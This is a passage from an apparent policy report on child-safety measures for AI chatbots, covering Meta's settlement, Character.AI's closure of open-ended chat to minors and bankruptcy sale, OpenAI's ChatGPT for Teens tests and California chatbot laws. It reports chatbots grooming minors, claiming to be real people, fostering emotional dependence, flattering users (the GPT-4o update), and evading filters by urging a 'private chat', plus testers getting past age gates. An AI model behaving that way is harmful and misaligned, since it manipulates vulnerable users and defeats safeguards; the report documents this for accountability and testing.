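Meta says it will pay about $5.3 billion of the total only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and each pay a matching amount. It argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. CBS made much the same argument before the family viewing hour. The condition also suits Meta, which keeps the money unless its rivals do the same. If they do, however, Meta must tighten its own limits on time spent and night-time use.

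James Steyer, head of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, credited the settlement to damaging evidence at the trial and pending legislation in California. Critics thought it left too much of the work to parents. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, noted that it does not address infinite scroll, the design that keeps adding posts as a user reaches the bottom. Béjar, who had testified at the trial, said the settlement "addresses but does not solve" the problems.

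None of the protections Meta listed covers its chatbots. The auditor can ask for the documents needed to check time limits and age assurance, but those documents probably do not include the current rules on what a chatbot may say to a child.

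## Character.AI: a companion service that closed open-ended chat to minors

In October 2025 Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Open-ended chat was its main product, and no law required the change. A year later the company filed for bankruptcy, and in December 2026 it chose a buyer that had existed for less than three weeks.

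### Characters written by users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI in 2021, and the service opened the following year. Any user can invent a character, describe its personality and publish it for others to talk to. The characters range from video game heroes to imitations of Elon Musk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Users may talk with a character for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

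The Comics Code's reviewers could read every page before it was printed, but nobody could review all of Character.AI's output in advance, because its characters, about 18 million of them, generate new replies for every user. When researchers for the campaign group ParentsTogether Action published their own character in 2025, it was available immediately and apparently went through no safety review.

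### The Garcia lawsuit

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October. Her complaint alleged that a chatbot had drawn her son into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (summarised in Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

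On the day Garcia sued, the company introduced changes meant to stop sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported that in December 2024 the company added a link to a suicide prevention line when a conversation touched on self-harm, and a reminder after an hour of chatting. In March 2025 the company added a weekly report for parents on how long their child had spent on the service and with which characters. But the teenager had to enter the parent's email address, and could hide the habit by not doing so.

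### Is a chatbot's output speech?

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not convinced her that words strung together by a language model should qualify. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

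The answer affects how seriously companies should take the threat of legislation. If chatbot output has the same protection as video games, a law that keeps minors away from companion chatbots would have to survive strict scrutiny, which California's video game law failed in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, so companies could discount the threat. If it doesn't, legislators have much more room to restrict minors' access. The ruling also raised the financial risk of inaction even without a new law, because Garcia could now seek damages from a jury.

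Conway's ruling is a fragile precedent, though. She ruled before the two sides had tested the evidence, other courts need not follow her, and the settlement meant that no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Another judge could well disagree, because users who write characters and read their replies have free speech interests of their own. The Supreme Court has reversed itself on a similar question, recognizing films as protected speech 37 years after ruling that they were not.

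### Fifty hours on children's accounts

Before the age limit, outside testers repeatedly found the protections for teenagers weak. Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reported that testers easily got around both the age gates and Character.AI's restrictions for teenagers. Futurism found that accounts registered to 14-, 16- and 17-year-olds could no longer reach certain characters, including some based on *The Hunger Games*, but an account with an adult's age could.

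The most detailed test was ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), carried out with the Heat Initiative, a child safety organisation. Adult researchers created accounts for five fictional children aged 12 to 15. The 12-year-old's account gave her age as 13, the minimum. For each child, the researchers chose ten popular characters and talked to each one for 15 minutes, stating the child's age in the first five minutes. They then held longer conversations with the 26 characters that had contributed their own ideas and questions.

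In about 50 hours they counted 669 harmful replies:

| Category | Replies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 | A 34-year-old "teacher" confessed romantic feelings to a 12-year-old |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 | Characters insisted that they were real people |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 | A character proposed staging a kidnapping and demanding a ransom |
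| Mental health risks | 58 | A character explained how to hide from parents that a 13-year-old had stopped taking antidepressants |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 | A character helped to plan the humiliation of a transgender teenager |

This is about one harmful reply every five minutes, but an ordinary teenager might see fewer, because the researchers dropped the characters that said little, sometimes raised sensitive subjects themselves and in some chats encouraged the romance. One bad conversation could also add many replies to the total. The figure is a rate per minute, so it can't be compared with the compliance rates for game shops. Both groups were campaigning for stricter protection of children, but they published full transcripts, so anyone can check their judgement.

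The transcripts also show how the filters failed. In several conversations, they stopped a sexual scene but the character continued the romance. After one message was blocked, the character urged the 12-year-old to move to a "private chat". In another conversation, a "therapist" character asked a girl her age, and the filter blocked her from typing 13, even though that was the age on her account. The company's rules covered individual messages, but much of the harm the researchers recorded built up over a whole conversation.

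### What the company closed, and what it left open

On 29 October 2025, less than two months after that report, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and lower the limit over the following weeks. The company cited questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). This was a notable concession, because it had previously tried mostly to improve those controls.

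Minors kept their accounts. They could still read their old chats and generate images, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, and the company promised new ways to make videos, stories and streams with characters. Sherwood News reported that the deadline did not immediately apply to some of the heaviest teenage users, who could keep chatting for an hour at a time during a grace period of several weeks, to "help minimize disruption". A gradual exit may have been kinder to these users, who were presumably the most attached to their characters, but it also kept them in chats the company had decided were unsuitable.

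As recently as August 2025, the service accepted whatever age a user entered. To enforce the new limit, it built a model that estimates age from a user's conversations and other data. Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025) explained that adults whom the model mistook for minors could prove their age to an outside company with an identity document. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults initially received warnings that they might lose access to chat but had no way to verify their age.

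The opposite error, treating a minor as an adult, is harder for outsiders to measure and more important. A tester would have to open accounts with an adult's date of birth, chat the way a 14-year-old might, and record how long the age model took to classify the user as a minor. In a test published in January, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) found that the guardrails on therapy characters weakened in longer conversations. Two characters eventually supported a user's wish to come off antidepressants and supplied a plan for reducing the dose. This suggests the conversations still carried risks for anyone who could start one, including a minor whom the age model had missed, but the test did not measure how many minors it missed.

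### Why the company acted when it did

The lawsuits were probably the main reason for the ban, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) drew the same conclusion from the timing. The company made its first safety changes on the day Garcia sued, a year before the ban, but added only filters and reminders. Over the next year, Conway let her case proceed, testers showed that the filters were not enough, and more families sued. By the time of the ban, the company faced what Bloomberg Government called a "raft" of suits.

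A federal bill is a weaker explanation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors on 28 October, one day before the company announced its decision. An age-estimation system and a new product for teenagers take more than a day to plan, so the senators' announcement itself can't have been the cause. But the company may have expected the bill, and California had enacted a chatbot law earlier that month, though without such a ban.

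Investors may also have influenced the decision, though this is only a guess. Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture capital firm, had backed the company, and an investor would have reason to want fewer lawsuits of unpredictable size.

Some evidence suggests that the company acted out of conscience. Karandeep Anand, who had become chief executive in June, said that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment". The company also went further than the law required, and described its decision as more conservative than its competitors' policies. But Futurism pointed out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. If the company had studied how long conversations affect teenagers, publishing the results would have made its explanation more convincing and helped other companies decide what to do.

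The decision also lost the company a fairly small share of its users. SiliconANGLE put the loss at about 10 per cent of 20 million, though minors who had registered as adults would make the true share larger. That is a modest loss if it reduces the risk of a large verdict. In the economic model of self-regulation, a company in that position would close the chats even without a moral motive.

### Self-regulation or damage control?

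One reading is that self-regulation worked here much as it had in film and comics. Public alarm and legal pressure grew, and a company withdrew its main product from children before Congress had voted on anything. Unlike the Production Code, the limit did not restrict adults' conversations. Anand told CNBC, "we hope this raises the bar for everybody else".

In Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, Meetali Jain, whose organisation represented Garcia, called the age limit a "classic move in the tech industry's playbook", in which a company launches a product worldwide and makes small changes after it has hurt young people. She argued that age limits should have been there from the start, and that the ban did not change the incentives behind the design, since adults can be manipulated too.

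The chronology favours Jain's account. Character.AI let teenagers use its chatbots for about three years and closed open-ended chat to them some 20 months after Setzer's death. The comics publishers also acted late, but researchers had not established the harm that people feared from comics, whereas parents had complained to Character.AI about specific things its chatbots had said to their children. The Comics Code also covered most of its industry, while Character.AI acted alone, so teenagers who lost access could open another companion app.

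The strongest point for the first reading is the seriousness of the final measure. The company ended open-ended chat for minors instead of adding another filter, which is more than most schemes in film, television or games required of their members. Pressure from courts can evidently produce a substantial promise, but here it took a year of litigation.

The promise also did not protect Character.AI from claims about its past conduct. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle several families' lawsuits. The same month, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued, alleging that the company had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. It was the first state case against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

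### When the company that made the promise is sold

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with debts of more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Losing teenage users probably hurt the business too, but the company did not name that as a cause.

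The company held an auction on 1 December. According to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, the winner was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, formed on 13 November and backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, which was named only because the judge insisted. The winner bid over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, for the platform, the brand and the AI models, The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney is paying another $20 million, partly for a licence to some of the technology. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

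In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent the law allows. Such a sale lets a buyer take over a business without most of the seller's debts. A voluntary commitment is weaker than a debt because nobody holds a claim under it. The limit on teenagers' chats will therefore last only if the new owner chooses to keep it, or if a law, the sale contract or the court's order requires it. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the buyer was "committed to maintaining" its safety and privacy standards, but did not mention the limit. A newly formed company also has little reputation to lose if it drops the limit.

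A more immediate dispute concerned users' data. The platform has more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Some of the chats deal with self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The company had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company argued that the same policy allowed it to transfer data along with the business, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

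A coalition of 39 states and the District of Columbia had asked for nine conditions on any transfer. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that the company's draft contract for bidders included none of them. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, partly because the buyer would have no duty to honour users' requests to delete their data. A privacy ombudsman joined the case that month to advise the court.

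After the auction, the company said it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the buyer. This is a concession, but it can cover only the minors the company knows about. If a 14-year-old registered as a 20-year-old and the age model failed to identify her as a minor, her conversations will go to the new owner along with the adults' chats.

The AI models pose a further difficulty because the company trained them on users' conversations and is selling them too. Kentucky alleges that those conversations included children's emotional disclosures. Jones argues that deleting a child's chats would not remove what a model had already learned from them. Jones also points out that in 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy any models it had built with data from children under 13. That order came from a case the federal government brought over the data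 itself. The bankruptcy judge has a different task, which includes getting creditors a good price, and the buyer is paying partly for the models.

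## OpenAI: teen protections in ChatGPT and what tests found

Character.AI stopped teenagers from using its main product, but OpenAI kept them on ChatGPT and promised that the chatbot would treat them differently from adults. In a 2026 survey, 40 per cent of 9- to 17-year-olds named ChatGPT as a chatbot they had used, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, which is part of Common Sense Media, ran the same tests on ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced its largest set of teen protections.

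### Promises after the Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use by getting around ChatGPT's safeguards and using the service without a parent's permission. But on the day his parents sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

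Within weeks OpenAI announced parental controls and said it would route sensitive conversations to more cautious models, as TechRadar's *Here's how ChatGPT parental controls will work* reported. It also promised under-18s a separate version of ChatGPT that would block sexual content and, in rare cases of acute distress, might involve the police (CBS News' *OpenAI says it is rolling out new safety measures for ChatGPT users*). Over the next year it made four main commitments:

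| Date | Commitment | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Parents can change settings and receive alerts if a teenager shows signs of acute distress | Teenagers whose account is linked to a parent's |
| December 2025 | Published rules on how ChatGPT should behave with under-18s | Users OpenAI treats as under 18 |
| January 2026 | Software looks for minors among accounts registered to adults | Users of consumer plans |
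| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens, which adds study tools, alerts about eating disorders and stricter limits on friend-like behaviour | Users of free and paid personal plans whose stated or predicted age is under 18 |

The December rules are a section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. They require the model to take extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic roleplay and requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour, according to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*. Meta's rules for its chatbots became public only through a leak, but OpenAI published its own, so testers can compare ChatGPT's replies with them.

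### How the protections work

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI switches on for some accounts, not a separate app or model. Users who give an age between 13 and 17 when they sign up get it automatically. For everyone else, OpenAI uses a model to predict age from how long the account has existed, when its owner is active, what they talk about and the age they gave.

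In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI promised to "default to a safer experience" when it is unsure of someone's age. Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can send a selfie or an identity document to an outside company, Persona. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) noted that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content on ChatGPT. If it does, failing to spot a minor will have worse consequences.

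A parent can set controls only after the teenager agrees to link their accounts. The parent can then block ChatGPT at certain hours, turn off features such as voice and image generation, and stop OpenAI from using the teenager's chats to improve its models, as it does by default. The parent cannot read the chats. Either can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

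When OpenAI's systems detect a possible risk of self-harm, trained reviewers assess the case and decide whether to contact the parent by email, text message or phone notification. In the German edition of its announcement, *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025), OpenAI said it would rather send an occasional false alarm than stay silent. Its *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* warns that alerts are "not real-time monitoring" and may miss some concerns. OpenAI may also notify parents if conversations suggest an eating disorder or if it closes the teenager's account over violence.

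Like Meta's parental supervision, this design gives teenagers some privacy, which matters most to those whose parents are a danger to them. But reviewers have to decide which conversations are serious enough to alert a parent, and a parent who hears nothing can't tell whether all is well or the system missed something.

### The same questions before and after launch

OpenAI promised "stronger built-in safety protections" in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute tested teen accounts between 13 July and 17 August, the day before the announcement, and again between 25 August and 28 September, after confirming that its accounts had the new version. It ran more than 4,000 prompts in total.

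For the mental health tests, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers then sent the prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and recorded what ChatGPT recommended:

| Share of replies to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific type of professional | 68% | 58% |
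| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed about 52 of the 201 referrals, or just over one in four. It had missed 23 per cent before the launch, so most of the problem was already there. A reply counted as a missed referral could still tell the teenager to talk to a parent, and 94 per cent of replies recommended a trusted adult.

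The fall in hotline referrals is more worrying. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression prompts, from 64 to 32 per cent on psychosis prompts, and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm prompts. On drug and alcohol prompts, it rose from 4 to 58 per cent.

The institute requires a chatbot to offer a crisis resource in at least 95 per cent of warranted cases, because a single miss can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on three of the five severe harms the institute tests for: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect a loss of contact with reality. It offered a crisis resource in 88 per cent of warranted cases involving suicide and self-harm, the same as before the launch.

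ChatGPT also asked questions far less often. Before the launch, nearly every reply to the crisis prompts contained one, often a safety check such as whether the user felt faint. Afterwards, only 13 per cent did. When a user in one test wrote that a friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering, ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was.

The institute's clinicians, however, judged many of the replies medically sound, and some better than those from July. ChatGPT refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum number of calories to live on, declined to help her hide her behaviour from her mother and told her to see a doctor. It also refused every request for explicit sexual roleplay, before and after the launch, and generally did not assist with suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

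The before-and-after design is a strength, but it can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT for Teens because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September for unrelated reasons. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed with each other, and the three-point fall in referrals of any kind amounts to about six replies. The fall in hotline referrals is larger and harder to dismiss.

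OpenAI replied that its own, larger dataset shows ChatGPT giving under-18s more hotline information over the period (Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*). Both findings could be true. If more teenagers used ChatGPT, or more of them raised these subjects, it could show more hotlines in total while naming one in a smaller share of the conversations that needed it. OpenAI could settle this by publishing that share.

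### No alerts in an hour

To test parental alerts, the institute created more than a dozen free accounts and linked each to a parent's account. Testers then chatted as four invented teenagers: one who was suicidal, one who was harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the teenager described the danger explicitly in every one. No parent account received an alert.

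In the longer mental health tests, the institute received four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch each came within an hour. None of the alerts after the launch gave the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell how recent the danger was.

OpenAI said most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, "making their findings inaccurate", according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Accounts apparently have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. The institute checked and found that it had linked some accounts for less than three hours and others for longer. It stood by its conclusions but did not say how many accounts were in each group.

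OpenAI's objection is a good one for the accounts in the first group, but it does not explain the silence on the others. The delay is also a weakness, because a parent might well link the accounts on the evening they become worried about a child. Parents could not have known about the delay, since OpenAI added it to its help page only after seeing the institute's draft.

The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is, because only accounts with weeks of difficult conversations produced any. That is possible, but four alerts are weak evidence for it. Those accounts had also been linked for a long time, so the delay could explain part of the pattern. The evidence better supports the institute's narrower finding that a parent cannot rely on an alert the first time a teenager describes a crisis.

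The objection also leaves the referral results alone. ChatGPT does not need a linked parent to name a hotline.

### A 13-year-old with an adult's account

The institute also registered several accounts to 19-year-olds and used them as a young teenager might. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and needing a lift from a parent. Some said outright that they were 13 and in middle school. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version.

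OpenAI told Fried that it looks for several signals and can take up to two weeks to predict an age, so the test was too short to show that the system would never have caught these users. A single statement about age can be unreliable, because adults joke, write fiction and share their accounts with their children. OpenAI said that users get some extra content protection while the system is predicting their age, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

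But in January OpenAI had promised to use the safer version when it was unsure of a user's age. If an account's owner claims to be 19 and then says she is 13, her age is clearly uncertain. OpenAI could switch on the full teen protections at once and let adults remove them by proving their age. This would annoy some adults, but it would be a more natural reading of the promise.

### Homework and friendship

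Some of the disagreement is about what OpenAI promised. Parents can set Study Hours, when new chats start in a mode that guides the student through a problem without giving the answer. The institute found that a teenager could leave this mode by deleting the word "@study" from a message. OpenAI said this was intentional, because teachers and teenagers had advised it to make the feature flexible. Its help page says that Study Hours do not restrict access to ChatGPT, but a parent who set the schedule could easily expect more.

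OpenAI announced that ChatGPT's homework reminders would recognise when a teenager was trying to shortcut an assignment and "redirect them toward Study Mode". A reminder appeared in 91 per cent of the institute's tests, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments. Before the launch, it had completed about 80 per cent of assignments.

The updated rules for under-18s also prohibit language that encourages emotional dependence or implies that ChatGPT has feelings. The institute sent 168 prompts about friendship and everyday life, and most replies changed little after the launch. ChatGPT said its favourite colour was "probably deep blue". When a user mentioned friends who thought the user talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me", exactly as it had in July. It declined to be anyone's boyfriend, but it answered the question "Are you cheating on me?" as a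 partner would.

The replies fail the standard OpenAI chose, although a favourite colour is harmless on its own and a 15-year-old might find a chatbot that refused to name one tiresome. In OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 parental controls, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media called them "a good starting point". After the new tests, he said that ChatGPT for Teens "isn't actually acting that differently" from its predecessor (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

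Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" and urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off it, even though the group receives funding from OpenAI and so had some reason to be lenient.

Earlier tests had similar results. In August 2025, before any of these protections existed, the Center for Countering Digital Hate classed more than half of about 1,200 ChatGPT responses to testers posing as teenagers as dangerous, MarketBeat reported. That November, Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT and three rival chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but still often failed to recognise other mental health conditions. The same month, the Family Online Safety Institute found problems with age assurance and with delays before parental controls took effect, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

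These groups used different prompts and standards, so their figures do not form a trend. Together, though, the results suggest that OpenAI has made more progress in stopping ChatGPT from giving harmful instructions than in getting a troubled teenager to a person who can help. Blocking harmful instructions is probably easier, because a filter can recognise a request for something dangerous. To get a teenager help, the model has to detect distress that the user may only hint at.

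### Adults in crisis

Parental alerts don't apply to adults, and OpenAI says it wants to "treat adults like adults". The company made its main commitments to adults in distress after a faulty update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. Users soon noticed that the updated model, released on 25 April 2025, praised almost anything they wrote. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

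OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of its own testers had felt the model was slightly off, but it did well in formal evaluations and user trials, so the company released it. None of the checks before release measured flattery. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. A companion that agrees with everything may badly harm a person who is losing touch with reality.

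In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users, so these percentages meant roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The estimates show how many people a small flaw could affect, but not that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many people in any large population are suicidal or psychotic.

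OpenAI said it had worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve the model's replies. On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, it scored the new version as behaving properly 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. It also promised to test future models for emotional dependence and for mental health emergencies other than suicide. OpenAI chose the test conversations and set the standard, and the clinicians who reviewed such replies agreed with one another only about three-quarters of the time. The 9 per cent failure rate comes from unusually hard cases, so it does not measure how often the model fails across all 1.2 million people.

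OpenAI has since added Trusted Contact, which lets an adult name one person whom the company may notify about a serious risk of suicide. The feature respects the user's choice, but it depends on people setting it up while they are well. It also covers only suicide, so it would not help a user who had come to believe that ChatGPT was revealing a conspiracy to him.

Much of the other evidence about adults comes from lawsuits. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) notes seven suits over psychological harm. Six adults or their families, and the family of a 17-year-old, filed them in November 2025. Four of the seven users had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too quickly, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously flattering. These are allegations about the worst cases, and can't show how often ChatGPT helps or harms a distressed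 adult. An outside tester would struggle to find out, because it is hard to fake weeks of growing delusion and unethical to let a real delusion develop.

### When a safety claim becomes a legal risk

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by citing OpenAI's web page for parents and responding, "Not so." The state also objected to LinkedIn advertisements that told parents ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections" (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*). Among other things, it asked the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe (EPIC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

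On 12 June, New York subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The states demanded documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, minors and older people, and the internal policies that govern its models (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*). OpenAI said it was cooperating. A subpoena can obtain information unavailable to test accounts, such as how many alerts the reviewers decided not to send.

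On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes the main allegations. Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said, "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans." Arizona alleged that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it.

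Adam Raine's parents have to connect ChatGPT's replies to their son's death, but a state bringing a deception case usually doesn't have to prove that a company's claim led to a particular injury. It generally has to show that the claim was likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something that matters to them. OpenAI's advertising of its parental alerts is open to the same kind of challenge as the M rating on *Grand Theft Auto*, although no law required the alerts or the rating.

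Penalties can also add up quickly, because many states count each misleading statement or affected consumer as a separate violation. New Mexico's $25 billion privacy award against Facebook came to less than $600 for each of 43 million violations. Florida's law can make executives personally liable if they directed or knowingly permitted the deception, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. The state named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

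The earlier condition for keeping a pledge, *K* ≤ *d* × (*p* − *q*) × *L*, can include this risk. If somebody notices a breach, which has probability *d*, let *s* be the chance that a state then sues and wins, and *F* the penalty. The condition becomes

*K* ≤ *d* × [(*p* − *q*) × *L* + *s* × *F*]

In the earlier example, keeping the pledge cost 20 million dollars a year, while breaking it had an expected cost of only 8 million, given a 0.2 chance that the breach would be noticed. Now suppose a noticed breach also carries a one-in-four chance of a 500-million-dollar penalty. The expected cost of breaking the pledge rises to 33 million, so keeping it becomes cheaper. Even if legislators lost all interest, the expected cost of a breach would still be 25 million.

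OpenAI told Levy that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and that under-18s need a parent's permission. The institute found that nobody checks for this permission at sign-up. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning or other practical purposes. These figures are relevant to whether the product is mostly useful, but an average can hide a small number of teenagers who talk to it for hours. The company added that it wanted policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company", the same concern about competitors that CBS raised in 1974 and Meta in 2026.

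OpenAI's best defence in court may be its careful wording. It promised alerts in "limited high-risk situations" and safeguards "designed to reduce" exposure to harmful content, and it said in 2025 that its guardrails were not foolproof. The states will probably rely on OpenAI's bolder claims, such as "always-on", and argue that few parents read the help pages. The institute's results may help the states, but only with some claims. Florida sued before ChatGPT for Teens existed, so a test from September can't show that an advertisement from the spring was false.

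Like the penalties against Meta, these suits could lead a company to promise less instead of protecting users better. After the institute's tests, OpenAI could have made alerts work as soon as a parent links an account, or at least warned parents prominently during set-up. Its only known response was to add a sentence about the delay to a help page, which made the promise more accurate but didn't protect teenagers any sooner. The eight states have asked for court-ordered safeguards as well as penalties, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

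## California, 2025 to 2026: from vetoed bill to chatbot law

In September 2025, while OpenAI was introducing its first parental controls, the California legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder one in October and vetoed the other, but promised to help develop a replacement. OpenAI and Common Sense Media then each planned to put its own measure on the state ballot. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, a detailed law on chatbots and children that OpenAI by then supported.

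California defines a companion chatbot broadly, as an AI system that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. This can include ChatGPT as well as services built around characters.

### The signed bill and the vetoed one

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 requires companies to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. An earlier version of the bill also required outside audits, but the Assembly removed that requirement, according to the Senate Rules Committee's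 *SB 243* (2025).

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, went much further. As introduced, it would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's data (Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025)). The version that passed covered only companion chatbots. It would have barred companies from offering one to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of behaviour such as encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual conversations or putting flattery ahead of the facts.

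Industry groups argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet that standard, so companies would have to exclude everyone under 18. For example, a chatbot might give ordinary weight-loss advice without knowing that the user had an eating disorder. Newsom accepted the argument, writing in his veto message that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025).

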